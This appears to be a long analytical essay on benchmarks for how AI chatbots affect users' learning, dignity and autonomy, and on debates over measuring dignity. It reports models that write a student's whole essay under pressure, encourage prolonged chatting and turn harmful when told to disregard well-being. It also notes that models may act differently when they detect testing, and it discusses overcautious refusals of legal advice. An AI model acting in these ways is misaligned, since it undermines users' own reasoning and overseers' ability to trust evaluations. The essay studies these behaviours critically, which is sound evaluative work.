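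### One metric from research to score

Some research has found that people judge claims better when an AI system prompts them to reason for themselves. To turn this finding into a metric, the team needs a behaviour that a judge can look for in a transcript, such as inviting the user to weigh the options. The metric is positive because the team counts this behaviour as good.

In the team's example, a learner is deciding between a design course and a programming course and asks the model to choose. At the third turn, the learner adds that enrolment closes soon. The judge checks whether the model invites the learner to compare the courses against their own interests and priorities. A model that only writes its own comparison does not pass, however good the comparison is. The metric uses six conversations per model, so a model that passes four scores 67 per cent.

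Some conversations are harder to judge because the model changes its approach partway through. A simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra whether to leave a stable but stagnant job for a more promising one in an expensive city, far from family and friends. Terra began with a framework for comparing the two. When the user got frustrated and demanded an answer, it wrote "Turn down this offer", and when the user challenged this, it went back to discussing trade-offs. Someone who read only Terra's last message would have missed the earlier failure. Each metric can therefore include a short rule for how the judge should weigh conflicting evidence.

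### What the ten models did

Across all ten models, the judge found the desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of evaluations on positive metrics. The models avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1 per cent of evaluations on negative metrics.

| Part of life | Good behaviour shown | Bad behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
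| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| All metrics | 68.7% | 53.1% |

The results on learning were the worst in both columns. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline for a psychology paper. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it supplied the thesis, the outline and then the whole essay, "ready to paste in". It later refused to invent citations, but it had already done the student's thinking.

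These are stress tests in which a simulated user keeps pressing the chatbot, so the 16.3 per cent does not mean that chatbots undermine learning in five out of six ordinary conversations. The positive and negative metrics test different behaviours, so the gap between the two columns does not show that avoiding harm is harder than helping. Comparisons between models are more informative. The models ranged from 59.2 to 75.1 per cent on positive metrics but from 29.8 to 68.4 per cent on negative ones, so they differ much more in how well they avoid harm than in how helpful they are.

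Results for single metrics rest on few conversations. Models offered teenagers small steps to try for themselves 26.7 percentage points less often than they offered them to adults, but with 30 conversations per age group, that is a difference of eight conversations. All ten models scored zero on one set of negative metrics, about intruding on users' planning. The team sensibly wants to audit that rubric before blaming the models, since the rubric itself may be flawed.

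### Checking the judge against experts

The team asked 19 outside experts in fields such as psychology and communication to review some of the conversations. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3 per cent of cases. The team also reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The team's figures imply that chance would produce agreement half the time, so κ = (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.667. This means the judge's level of agreement was two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

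That is a decent result from a small sample. The experts covered 162 conversations and 18 of the 809 metrics, and only 36 of the conversations had more than one reviewer. The experts thought the examples tested their metric properly in only 20 of 33 assessments, were unsure in ten and disagreed in three.

More worryingly, the experts often disagreed with each other. Pairs of experts gave the same rating (pass, borderline or fail) 44.4 per cent of the time when judging whether a model had properly supported a learner's reasoning. Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa, was 0.121, compared with 0.521 for whether a model had corrected a user's false sense of intimacy. The models therefore look worst in an area where experts have trouble agreeing on what good behaviour is. Some of the low scores on learning may reflect this disagreement, though a model that writes a student's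 entire essay clearly fails.

The models may also have detected that they were being tested and changed their behaviour in response. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tried to prevent this, for instance by checking transcripts for leaked instructions, but could not rule it out.

### Rankings and weights

Every conversation counts equally in the main scores, so a benchmark that contributes more metrics has more influence. Two benchmarks, a Stanford list of chatbot harms and the child-safety benchmark KORA, supply 183 of the 349 negative metrics. The team therefore recalculated the scores, weighting each benchmark equally. The table lists the five models that scored highest for avoiding bad behaviour.

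| Model | Each conversation equal | Each benchmark equal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% (5th) | 55.9% (5th) |

With equal weights, Luna and Sonnet 5 swap places, but less than a point separates second from fourth. The same five models lead under both weightings, and DeepSeek V4 Flash comes last. The benefits office could reasonably use ImpactBench to rule out the weakest models, but not to choose between Luna and Sonnet 5.

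The overall ranking is also a poor guide to some uses. GLM-5.2 came ninth of ten on positive metrics overall but first on those for creative support. The models' order on the positive financial metrics was roughly the reverse of their order on everything else (a correlation of −0.57), so an office that handles housing benefit should probably look at the financial results first. According to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, the project does not name a single best model. Yet its public "AI Nutrition Label" still gives each model an overall grade, and a busy buyer may look only at those grades, such as B- for Luna (0.71) and C+ for Sonnet 5 (0.69).

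### Other benchmarks and other ideas of good behaviour

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) presents the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which the technology company Gloo directed. It has 1,229 questions on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some questions have a correct answer. For the others, the model replies to a realistic situation, and LLMs acting as experts in each dimension score the reply. A reply about money can also gain or lose marks for character or meaning.

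The overall score is a geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores. A model with 80 points on six dimensions and 20 on the seventh gets 65.6, compared with 71.4 under an ordinary average. The best of the 28 models tested scored 72 out of 100, and faith, character and meaning were particular weaknesses.

Most of these dimensions come from Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, but Hilliard and colleagues added faith, partly because of research by Barna, a firm that studies faith and culture. Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Harvard programme, treats religious community as a path to flourishing rather than one of its main components. ImpactBench has no faith category among its 14 parts of life. A reply to a bereaved user could therefore lose marks for being secular on Hilliard and colleagues' benchmark but not on ImpactBench.

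Building Humane Technology, a Silicon Valley collective, created HumaneBench, also in 2025. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* describes 800 prompts on topics such as body image, unhealthy attachment and strained relationships. The collective tested 15 models under their normal instructions, then with instructions to prioritise human well-being or to disregard it. ForkLog reports that scores rose by an average of 16 per cent when models were told to prioritise well-being, but ten of the 15 became harmful when told to disregard it. Even under normal instructions, models encouraged people to keep chatting after hours of conversation.

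Those models now have successors, but the experiment shows how much a few lines of instructions can matter. ImpactBench mostly tested models without the instructions, memory and safeguards that a finished product would have, so the benefits office would need to test the supplier's actual chatbot.

AI companies publish their own tests. OpenAI's HealthBench, for example, uses rubrics written by physicians to score conversations about health. The physicians have expertise that most benchmark developers lack, but the test covers only one part of well-being, and OpenAI sells models that are scored on it. A benchmark's independence from AI companies is a matter of degree. ImpactBench tests two Google models and received support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org.

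ImpactBench includes metrics adapted from all three benchmarks, so its results allow a rough comparison. The same ten models passed 80.1 per cent of evaluations on positive metrics from the Flourishing AI Benchmark and 81.1 per cent on those from HealthBench, but only 64.4 per cent on those from HumaneBench. On negative metrics, the pass rates were 53.9, 58.3 and 34.0 per cent respectively. Harder scenarios may explain some of the difference, but a company could make the same model look better or worse by choosing which benchmark's results to report.

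The disagreement over direct advice may have the largest practical consequences. ImpactBench's negative metrics penalise models for diagnosing illnesses, recommending medicine without a clinician's involvement and giving inappropriate legal advice. On the metrics adapted from LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, models passed 84.0 per cent of positive evaluations and 23.7 per cent of negative ones, so they often explained the law well but went further than the team thought they should. If someone whose claim has been refused asks whether to appeal, a chatbot that tells her she has a strong case and should file by Friday might well fail such a metric, but it might also get her rent paid. Caution does far more harm to people who have nobody else to ask than to people who can ring a lawyer.

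Experts also disagree about whether closeness to an AI is harmful. Some of ImpactBench's outside reviewers doubted that it always is. Others wondered whether friends met online count as "real-world" social connection, and when a long productive session becomes too much use. The judge can apply a rule on any of these questions consistently even if the rule is wrong.

### Do better scores mean better lives?

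Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe their metrics as proxies and say that a model that passes a test of whether it supports agency may not make anyone more autonomous. They leave that link to future research, so ImpactBench still lacks evidence of predictive validity.

For some behaviours, evidence about outcomes hardly matters. People judge professionals partly by their conduct, and a lawyer who hides a deadline from a client has behaved badly even if the client wins. We can object to a chatbot that encourages a child to keep secrets from her parents without first studying the effects. But the case for asking a student guiding questions instead of answering depends on how the student does afterwards, and a benchmark can't test that with simulated students because they can't learn anything.

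The most relevant evidence is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers randomly assigned a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents to different kinds of 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the hobby group. More than 60 per cent of those given high-stakes advice said they had followed it.

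The advice group did not end up noticeably better off than the hobby group. The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and well-being into one score. Straight after the chat, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (95 per cent interval 0.03 to 0.15 lower), perhaps because thinking about a problem is less pleasant than talking about a hobby. At the follow-up, the advice group scored 0.02 lower (interval 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher). Symptoms of depression or anxiety got meaningfully worse for about 6 to 8 per cent of people in every group.

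Luettgau and colleagues also varied the chatbot's instructions. Some versions had safety instructions based on established psychological therapies, some were told to give practical steps, and some had personal information about the user. Only the personal information made a detectable difference to well-being, raising the score at follow-up by 0.05 compared with versions that lacked it, and those users were still no better off than the hobby group. Instructions based on good therapeutic practice would probably raise a chatbot's score on a well-being benchmark, but in this study they had no measurable effect on users' well-being.

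However, participants had only one 20-minute chat, and a filter removed the few replies that looked harmful. The comparison group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether talking to GPT-4o was better or worse than not using a chatbot. In both groups, people who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but that may be because they were more motivated to change.

Experts rate GPT-4o's advice highly. *When AI Gives Advice* reports two studies from 2025 with 210 participants. Experts rated advice from language models as warmer and more effective than the top-voted advice on Reddit, and GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. Luettgau and colleagues' trial used different advice, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that a high expert rating is weak evidence of a lasting benefit.

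*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal, non-personal or free conversation. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

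People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This is a correlation, and people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more. The differences between the assigned groups were small. Compared with free conversation, personal conversation raised loneliness by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4 and lowered dependence by 0.06 on a scale from 1 to 5. A designer who wanted to improve well-being would have to decide whether loneliness or dependence matters more.

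People who used the engaging voice scored 0.11 lower on emotional dependence than people who used text, although a benchmark developer might expect an emotionally expressive chatbot to make people more dependent. The advantage seemed to fade with heavy use. These figures also need caution because Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which the voices affected. People spent 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can undo the benefit of random assignment. The trial also can't show whether chatbots in general make people lonelier, because everyone in it used one.

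Repeated use can affect people in ways that a six-turn test won't detect. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a model every day for five days. Some models remembered earlier conversations, some had a summary of the user's survey answers, and some had no personal information. The researchers found that how useful people thought the AI was and how close they felt to it depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. Two models with identical scores on single conversations could therefore affect people differently if one of them brings users back every day.

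Some experiments connect chatbots' behaviour with effects on people. In the sycophancy experiments, approving replies made participants less willing to apologise. Akbulut and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Hannah Rose Kirk and others, in which chatbots that sought a relationship with users had some effect on attachment. These findings support specific metrics, such as those on flattery and dependence, much better than they support an overall grade.

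To test ImpactBench as a whole, researchers could randomly assign people to models with high and low scores and follow them for several months. With ten models, the correlation between scores and outcomes would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the study would detect only a strong relationship. Comparing two models would be easier. With about 1,570 people per model, or 3,140 in total, researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. That is more people than Luettgau and colleagues recruited, but a government or a large AI company could easily afford it.

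## Can dignity be measured?

Researchers can measure whether people feel respected, and an auditor can check some of the ways an office treats them. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about whether either amounts to measuring dignity. In 2025 the data-science journal *Patterns* published an exchange on this question as it applies to AI.

### The exchange in *Patterns*

Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025), in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, point out that the EU's AI Act mentions dignity six times, as both a value and a right, without defining it. The word is troubling partly because it has several meanings. If dignity is the equal worth of every person, nobody can lose it, so no AI system can take it away. People who say that a weapon or an algorithm violates dignity probably mean that it treats someone as if they had no such worth. Dignity in the sense of status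 can be lost, but it may refer to high rank, good manners or the standing a person earns by acting well, so a critic has to explain which of these the system damages.

People also appeal to dignity on both sides of the same dispute, as supporters and opponents of care robots for old people have done. A robot that helps a man to the toilet spares him embarrassment in front of a stranger, but it may also leave him with less human company. Providing sex robots might recognise the dignity of disabled people's sexual lives while offending the dignity of women.

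Rueda and colleagues also object that people often say "dignity" when they mean a more concrete value. Someone who says that an automated refusal violated a claimant's dignity may mean that the system discriminated against her, that it gave her no choice, or that no human was involved. The benefits office would respond to each differently, by testing for bias, offering a choice or hiring a caseworker. Rueda and colleagues want people to use the most concrete argument they can, but they don't propose banning the word.

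The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in a 2003 *British Medical Journal* editorial, "Dignity is a useless concept", that dignity in medical ethics means nothing beyond respect for persons or their autonomy, so doctors could drop the word without losing anything. If she is right, a dignity score adds nothing to good measures of respect and autonomy.

Eight months after Rueda and colleagues' article, Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues replied in *Patterns* with *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics* (2025). They agree that people use the word sloppily, but think this is easy to fix. They argue that anyone who writes about dignity should state which kind they mean and whether they are discussing what designers do to show respect or what users feel, then use a validated measure of it. Lamberton and colleagues have some stake in this, since two of the four wrote a book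 with Tom Wein, who helped develop one of the measures they cite.

They also argue that AI is so complex that only a similarly complex concept can guide it, whereas nobody needs to think about dignity when designing a stapler. This argument is weak because a list of separate values could cover a complex system just as well. Their better argument is that autonomy and equality help to form dignity but can't replace it.

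### Indicators that form a construct and indicators that reflect it

Lamberton and colleagues compare dignity to socioeconomic status, a person's social standing or class, which sociologists usually measure by income, education and occupation. These are formative indicators, which means that they make up the construct and need not agree with each other. A vicar may have two degrees and a small income, and a plumber may have no degree and a large income, so income alone would misplace both.

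Reflective indicators are signs of the construct. Depression, for instance, tends to cause low mood, poor sleep and loss of interest, so a questionnaire can ask about all three and expect the answers to rise and fall together. If *D* is the construct and *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are the indicators, the two models are:

Reflective: *x*ᵢ = λᵢ*D* + *e*ᵢ

Formative: *D* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ + *u*

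In the reflective model, λᵢ is how strongly the construct affects indicator *i*, and *e*ᵢ is error. In the formative model, the *w*s are the weights of the indicators, and *u* is anything else that contributes to the construct.

The difference between reflective and formative indicators affects how researchers check a scale. They often report Cronbach's alpha, which for *k* equally variable items with an average correlation of *r* is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Five items with an average correlation of 0.5 have an alpha of 0.83, which most researchers would accept. If the average correlation is 0.1, alpha is only 0.36. That is a bad result for reflective indicators, which are supposed to be signs of the same thing, but it is not a problem for formative ones. Leaving out one of several reflective indicators makes the scale slightly less precise, whereas leaving out a formative one changes what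 the scale measures.

At the benefits office, the formative indicators of dignified treatment might be whether the office gives claimants real choices, treats them equally and listens to them. An office could offer plenty of choices and still give worse service to people who speak little English. A measure of autonomy alone would miss this, just as a measure of income alone would miss the vicar's education.

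Lamberton and colleagues suggest measuring people's overall sense of dignity separately from the factors that form it. Researchers could then estimate how much each factor matters, and whether this differs between, say, a hospital and a benefits office. They could also use the same data to test Macklin's claim that dignity is a useless concept. If autonomy, fairness and respect fully predicted people's sense of dignity and all its effects, dignity would be little more than a convenient label. Macklin's claim would be harder to defend if those factors left something unexplained.

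There is some evidence that measures of dignity capture something that measures of respect do not. Thomas and Lucas found that scores on their Workplace Dignity Scale helped to explain burnout and plans to quit, even after accounting for respect from the organisation and meaningful work. *Dignity Is Distinct From Respect* (Andrejević et al., 2025) argues that treating people with dignity involves considering their self-conscious emotions, such as shame and embarrassment. For example, a clerk who asks a claimant about her incontinence across a crowded waiting room may humiliate her even while believing what she says and respecting her choices.

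The comparison with socioeconomic status also supports the sceptics' case. Researchers have never agreed on how to weight income against education, so two studies can rank the same family differently. Many researchers investigating why poorer people die younger analyse income and education separately, because they affect health differently and call for different policies. A benefits office trying to improve its service may likewise learn more from the separate factors than from an overall dignity score.

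### What dignity scales ask

The charity Catholic Relief Services avoids one of Rueda and colleagues' objections by claiming to measure only respect for dignity. According to its *CRS Guidance on Measuring Respect for Dignity in Programs* (2025), dignity is inherent in everyone, but respect for dignity varies and a project can influence it. For its scale for people in aid projects, the charity selected ten items from 18 after field tests, each with five possible answers. A separate index for its own staff has 14 items, ten about respect from the organisation and four about respect from supervisors. The charity developed this index from two staff surveys with 5,788 and 4,752 responses, according to its *CRS Human Dignity Index Guidance*.

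The Felt Respect for Dignity scale, which Wein and two colleagues developed at the research organisation IDinsight, would suit the benefits office better. It has only five items about one recent encounter with a service, covering whether people felt that the provider treated them with dignity and listened to their requests, and whether they felt respected, valued and supported. The developers tested it on 717 people in the United States, Morocco and China who had dealt with medical staff, financial firms, or police or security forces. Answers to the five items were correlated, as reflective indicators should be. An office can therefore use the scale to learn that claimants feel badly treated, but not why.

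One of those items contains the word "dignity" and leaves respondents to interpret it. Hitlin and Andersson's *The Science of Dignity* relies entirely on this approach, asking Americans whether there is dignity in their lives or in how others treat them. IDinsight's *2024 Dignity Report* argues that the same subjective questions work in different cultures because people can apply their own expectations of respectful treatment. However, two people who give the same answer may mean different things by it. Even IDinsight (2022), which wants aid organisations to take dignity more seriously, admits that there is little practical agreement on how to define or operationalise it.

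Other scales start from a definition. *Establishing a Dignity Scale* (Pirson, Piedmont and colleagues, 2023) defines dignity as the unconditional belief in the intrinsic value of life. Its scale covers people's sense of their own worth, behaviour that honours or violates it, and whether an organisation's culture protects it. The team checked that scores were stable over time and related to other measures as expected. However, IDinsight's *Measuring Guide Dignity* (2025) lists validation only in the United States and among online crowdworkers, who may have little in common with people claiming sickness benefit. The scale also mixes signs of dignity with things that plausibly cause it. Someone with a strong sense of her own worth can work for a company that violates it, and averaging the two scores would hide both facts.

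In the Patient Dignity Inventory, which the Canadian psychiatrist Harvey Chochinov and colleagues published in 2008, seriously ill patients rate 25 possible problems from 1 (not a problem) to 5 (an overwhelming problem). The problems include being unable to wash or dress, feeling like a burden to others, and not being treated with respect or understanding. A nurse can act on each answer separately, so the inventory is useful even if the 25 items don't measure a single quantity. However, most of the items would make little sense in a benefits office.

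A scale can be reliable even when it is unclear what it measures. The Workplace Dignity Scale has separate parts for dignity and indignity, which its developers regard as different experiences. *Validating the workplace dignity scale*, a study by other researchers, found both parts highly reliable but so closely related that the indignity part might be a by-product of how the questions were asked.

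### Who decides, and what they decide

Several experiments have used such scales to compare decisions by people and by AI. *Medical AI and human dignity* (Formosa, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) varied whether a health professional or an AI app made a decision, whether the decision favoured the patient, and whether it was a diagnosis or the allocation of a scarce resource (a kidney or a ventilator). In one diagnostic scenario, participants imagined having trouble reading and seeing dark patches. Either the professional or the app examined their eyes, took a scan, went through a checklist, and did or did not diagnose a serious eye disease, with all other details kept the same.

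The team recruited 743 North Americans and dropped 265 who failed attention checks. The remaining 478 each read two or three scenarios, which produced 1,191 sets of answers. Four questions measured respectful treatment, including whether the decision-maker had treated the participant with dignity. Five others measured dehumanisation, for example whether the participant felt treated like an object.

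Some of the same researchers ran a similar experiment on decisions at work. Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022), in *AI Decision Making with Dignity?*, asked 446 people to imagine that a manager or an algorithm had decided whether to hire, train, promote or fire them, give them a bonus or assign them certain work. The table gives the average scores from both experiments on scales from 1 to 5.

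| Measure and type of decision | Person, good result | AI, good result | Person, bad result | AI, bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect: kidney or ventilator | 3.55 | 3.37 | 3.06 | 2.80 |
| Respect: diagnosis | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.55 | 3.14 |
| Respect: work | 3.88 | 3.29 | 3.06 | 2.92 |
| Dehumanisation: kidney or ventilator | 2.62 | 3.31 | 3.01 | 3.52 |
| Dehumanisation: diagnosis | 2.50 | 3.17 | 2.78 | 3.26 |
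| Dehumanisation: work | 2.53 | 3.42 | 3.05 | 3.62 |

When the decision was about a kidney or ventilator, participants' sense of respect depended mostly on whether they got it. Getting it raised the respect score by about half a point, whereas having a person decide raised it by 0.18 to 0.26, which was not statistically significant. Dehumanisation depended more on who decided. People who got the kidney or ventilator from an AI felt more dehumanised than people a health professional had turned down (3.31 against 3.01).

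The two measures conflict for decisions at work. Participants felt more respected by an algorithm with good news than by a manager with bad news (3.29 against 3.06), but also more dehumanised (3.42 against 3.05). The benefits office could face a similar choice between an AI that approves more claims and caseworkers who approve fewer. It might prefer the AI if it measured respect and the caseworkers if it measured dehumanisation, although both scales are meant to capture dignified treatment.

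In the experiment on medical decisions, the eight combinations of conditions explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in respect and 12 per cent of the variation in dehumanisation. The scenarios also contained almost nothing about manners, so participants had to infer how respectfully they had been treated from who made the decision and what the outcome was. One wrote, "I felt treated with dignity and respect because I got a good result". A scale that mostly follows the result lacks discriminant validity as a measure of respect. But the result is not entirely irrelevant, because denying someone a ventilator may itself express a view of what her life is worth.

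In the diagnostic scenarios, Formosa and colleagues counted a diagnosis as the good result because it explained the patient's symptoms, but some participants were pleased to hear that they didn't have skin cancer.

People may object more to how they expect a machine to decide than to the machine itself. Dietvorst and Bartels, in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, tested this idea with decisions by a health insurer. In their first study, on a five-point scale, 707 people rated an algorithm 0.83 points more likely than an employee to maximise measured outcomes and disregard everything else. In a second study, people were more inclined to switch insurers if an algorithm decided which prescriptions to cover (3.38 out of 5) than if it decided who received advertisements (1.81).

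A later study with 1,605 people used only the prescription decision. Some participants learned that the new decision-maker would be trained to maximise concrete outcomes by weighing only measurable costs and benefits.

| Decision-maker | Intention to switch, no mention of maximising | Intention to switch, trained to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

Training the employee to maximise raised the score by 0.56, about 70 per cent of the original gap between employee and algorithm. It made much less difference for the algorithm, presumably because people already expected an algorithm to work that way. But the description combined maximising with ignoring whatever can't be measured, so participants may have objected mainly to the second part. It also didn't specify which outcome the insurer would maximise, and many people would assume it was profit.

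The study measured intentions to switch insurers, so it provides only indirect evidence about dignity. Still, if people dislike having morally serious decisions made by maximising a score, they may also object when the score measures well-being instead of cost per claim.

### People whom algorithms already evaluate

These experiments had no real consequences for participants' jobs or health. *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* (Qiu, Cheng and Yi, 2026) surveyed people with more at stake. They were aged 45 or over and worked at 12 Chinese banks, insurers and securities firms that scored their work automatically and used the scores in feedback and bonuses. The employees answered questions about algorithmic evaluation first, about dehumanisation a month later and about job satisfaction a month after that. The final analysis included 223 of the 400 people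 who began.

Employees who felt more strongly that algorithms evaluated them also felt more dehumanised. Both feelings were rated on five-point scales, and each extra point for algorithmic evaluation went with about 0.37 more points for dehumanisation. Each extra point for dehumanisation went with 0.50 fewer points of job satisfaction. This fits the experiments, but the survey measured each attitude only once, so unhappy employees may have been more conscious of the algorithm. The survey also had no comparison group of people evaluated only by managers. One of the dehumanisation questions asks whether the employer would readily replace the employee with a machine. Someone already scored by software might well believe this without feeling any less human.

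The averages are less alarming than the correlations. Employees averaged 2.09 out of 5 for dehumanisation and 4.24 for job satisfaction, so most seem to have been fairly content.

Some people may prefer an algorithm. According to the University of New Hampshire's *AI vs Human* (2025), the accounting researcher Yunshil Cha found that employees trusted computers more when they expected a supervisor's bias to influence their evaluation. *Socially excluded employees prefer algorithmic evaluation to human assessment* (Sugitani, Togawa and Motoki, 2025) reports a similar preference among people who feel left out at work, though it depends partly on culture. A claimant who has been sneered at by staff may also find a machine a relief. The office could therefore be misled if it asks only the general public which treatment feels more dignified, because the people who have experienced the most contempt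 may answer differently.

### When a warm chatbot refuses a valid claim

Suppose the office's system misreads a doctor's letter and refuses a claimant who is entitled to sickness benefit. The chatbot tells her kindly. She doesn't know about the misreading, so she may truthfully report that she felt listened to, respected and valued. A brusque caseworker who read the letter twice and approved the claim might score lower on some of the same items.

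Designers can change how respected people feel without changing the decision. In *Perceived algorithmic fairness* (2024), 801 people imagined applying for a job through an algorithm. Making the system more transparent or humanlike mainly affected how fairly they felt it treated and informed them. Unlike transparency, which can help people find a mistake, a humanlike manner may only make the mistake easier to accept.

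Philosophers who think a decision can itself be disrespectful would say that the office wronged the claimant regardless of how she felt. In *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, Rubel, Castro and Pham use cases from criminal sentencing and the evaluation of schoolteachers to argue that checking algorithmic decisions for bias and harm is not enough, because they can also fail to respect someone as an agent, a person who acts for reasons and can answer for what she does. A claimant who never learns the real reason for a refusal cannot respond to it.

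This is why Lamberton and colleagues separate designers' actions from users' experiences. In their example, a firm copies features that made customers in one country feel respected, but customers elsewhere may conclude that it hasn't bothered to find out what they need. Their experience is then worse than the designers intended, whereas at the benefits office the experience is better than the conduct.

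The office could audit conduct directly by checking, for a sample of refusals, whether the decision dealt with the evidence the claimant sent, whether the letter gave the actual reason, and whether a member of staff had the power to change the result. These checks have weaknesses too. For example, a supplier could pass the second one with a stock paragraph that is technically true but helps no one. The office should also keep the questionnaire, because humiliation is an injury in itself and often only the person humiliated can report it.

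Comparing the two kinds of evidence would show how far the office can trust the questionnaire. If claimants the office wrongly refused feel just as respected as those it rightly refused, the scale can't detect this kind of injustice. The office could also repeat the five questions after a successful appeal, when claimants know what went wrong. A large drop would show that the earlier scores depended on a false belief.

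### Dignity as a limit on action

Immanuel Kant's account of dignity raises a deeper problem for any score. As Formosa and colleagues explain, Kant distinguishes things that have a price, which can be replaced by something equivalent, from persons, whose dignity is above all price. Supplying another person cannot make up for the loss of one. Kant concludes that we must treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means.

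A score makes people's treatment interchangeable in just the way Kant objects to. Suppose the office has 10,000 claimants and publishes the names of 100 whom it suspects of fraud, without proof. Other people are frightened into honesty, and the office spends the savings on friendlier staff. Felt respect falls by 3 points for each of the 100 and rises by 0.1 for each of the other 9,900. The total change is

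9,900 × 0.1 − 100 × 3 = +690

so average felt respect goes up. If dignity is a quantity to maximise, the office has done well. If dignity is a limit on what the office may do, the policy was never open to it, however large the gain for everyone else.

German constitutional law treats dignity as a limit on what the state may do. Orwat (2024), in *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity*, describes the Federal Constitutional Court's "object formula", under which the state may not make a human being a mere object of its actions. In a 1969 decision on a compulsory household survey, the court held that the state may not register and catalogue people in their entire personality. In 2006 it struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because the state would be using the passengers' deaths to save others.

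Orwat applies these ideas to automated decisions, such as those on credit and welfare. An algorithm typically sorts a person into a category built from data about other people, and nobody examines that person's own situation. Orwat sees the greatest danger where people depend heavily on the decision, as welfare claimants do, and where the system discriminates by characteristics such as ethnicity or disability.

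Respecting a limit also differs from minimising the number of violations. Suppose that publicly shaming one innocent claimant would deter enough fraud to spare five others a degrading home inspection. An office that minimised violations would shame her, but one that treated the limit as what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a side constraint would refuse, because the constraint governs how the office itself treats each person.

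Lamberton and colleagues accept that affirming dignity may sometimes rank below scientific discovery or efficiency, which seems to conflict with Kant's view that dignity can't be traded for other goods. The two positions are compatible if they concern different things. For example, an office can reasonably decide that paying claims a week sooner matters more than writing warmer letters, since Kant's limit applies to treating somebody as a mere object, which a slightly cold letter hardly does.

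Deciding where the limit lies is difficult. Rueda and colleagues warn that appeals to dignity can end discussion, and an absolute prohibition is more likely than most to do so. Dietvorst and Bartels doubt that developers could build every relevant moral rule into a maximising algorithm, because the rules are numerous and often conflict. A strict reading of the object formula might also require a caseworker to examine every claim individually, and people could lose their homes while they waited. Orwat cites the legal scholar Höfling's more workable test of whether other safeguards still protect a person's standing as a subject. The office might then decide simple claims automatically, provided that claimants could get their own case reviewed by a caseworker with the power to overturn the result.

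Measurement is still useful if dignity is a limit, but the office would look for individual breaches instead of trying to raise an average. Rare breaches are hard to find by sampling. If auditors check 300 randomly chosen files and find none, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent (at the usual 95 per cent confidence level), or 100 people among 10,000 claimants. The office would also need a complaints process that claimants know about and aren't afraid to use, and staff who can put each case right.

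## Can autonomy be measured?

Autonomy is easier than dignity to break into measurable parts, but a person can score high on one part and low on another. A claimant may feel free while a chatbot steers her, or have plenty of options but no settled view of what she wants. Researchers have asked people how free they feel, scored how assistants treat users' choices, and counted the outcomes a person can bring about. The results can conflict because these methods are based on different ideas of what autonomy is.

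### Endorsement, options and support

Suppose a claimant drops her appeal. On Harry Frankfurt's theory of free will, which other philosophers adopted as a model of autonomy, whether the decision was fully her own depends on her attitude to the desire she acted on. It was if she preferred to spend the spring with her children and wholeheartedly wanted to act on that preference, but not if she was exhausted and wishes that exhaustion hadn't determined her choice.

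One difficulty is that people disapprove of some traits that are plainly their own. Partly because of such objections, Gerald Dworkin stopped requiring people to identify with their desires and asked only that they be able to question whether they do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Manipulation is harder to deal with. If the chatbot has persuaded the claimant that only greedy people appeal, she may sincerely endorse giving up. Someone would then have to check whether the endorsement is really hers, then check that check, without end. Some philosophers therefore look at how a person came to have her motives, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A questionnaire filled in on one afternoon records little of that history.

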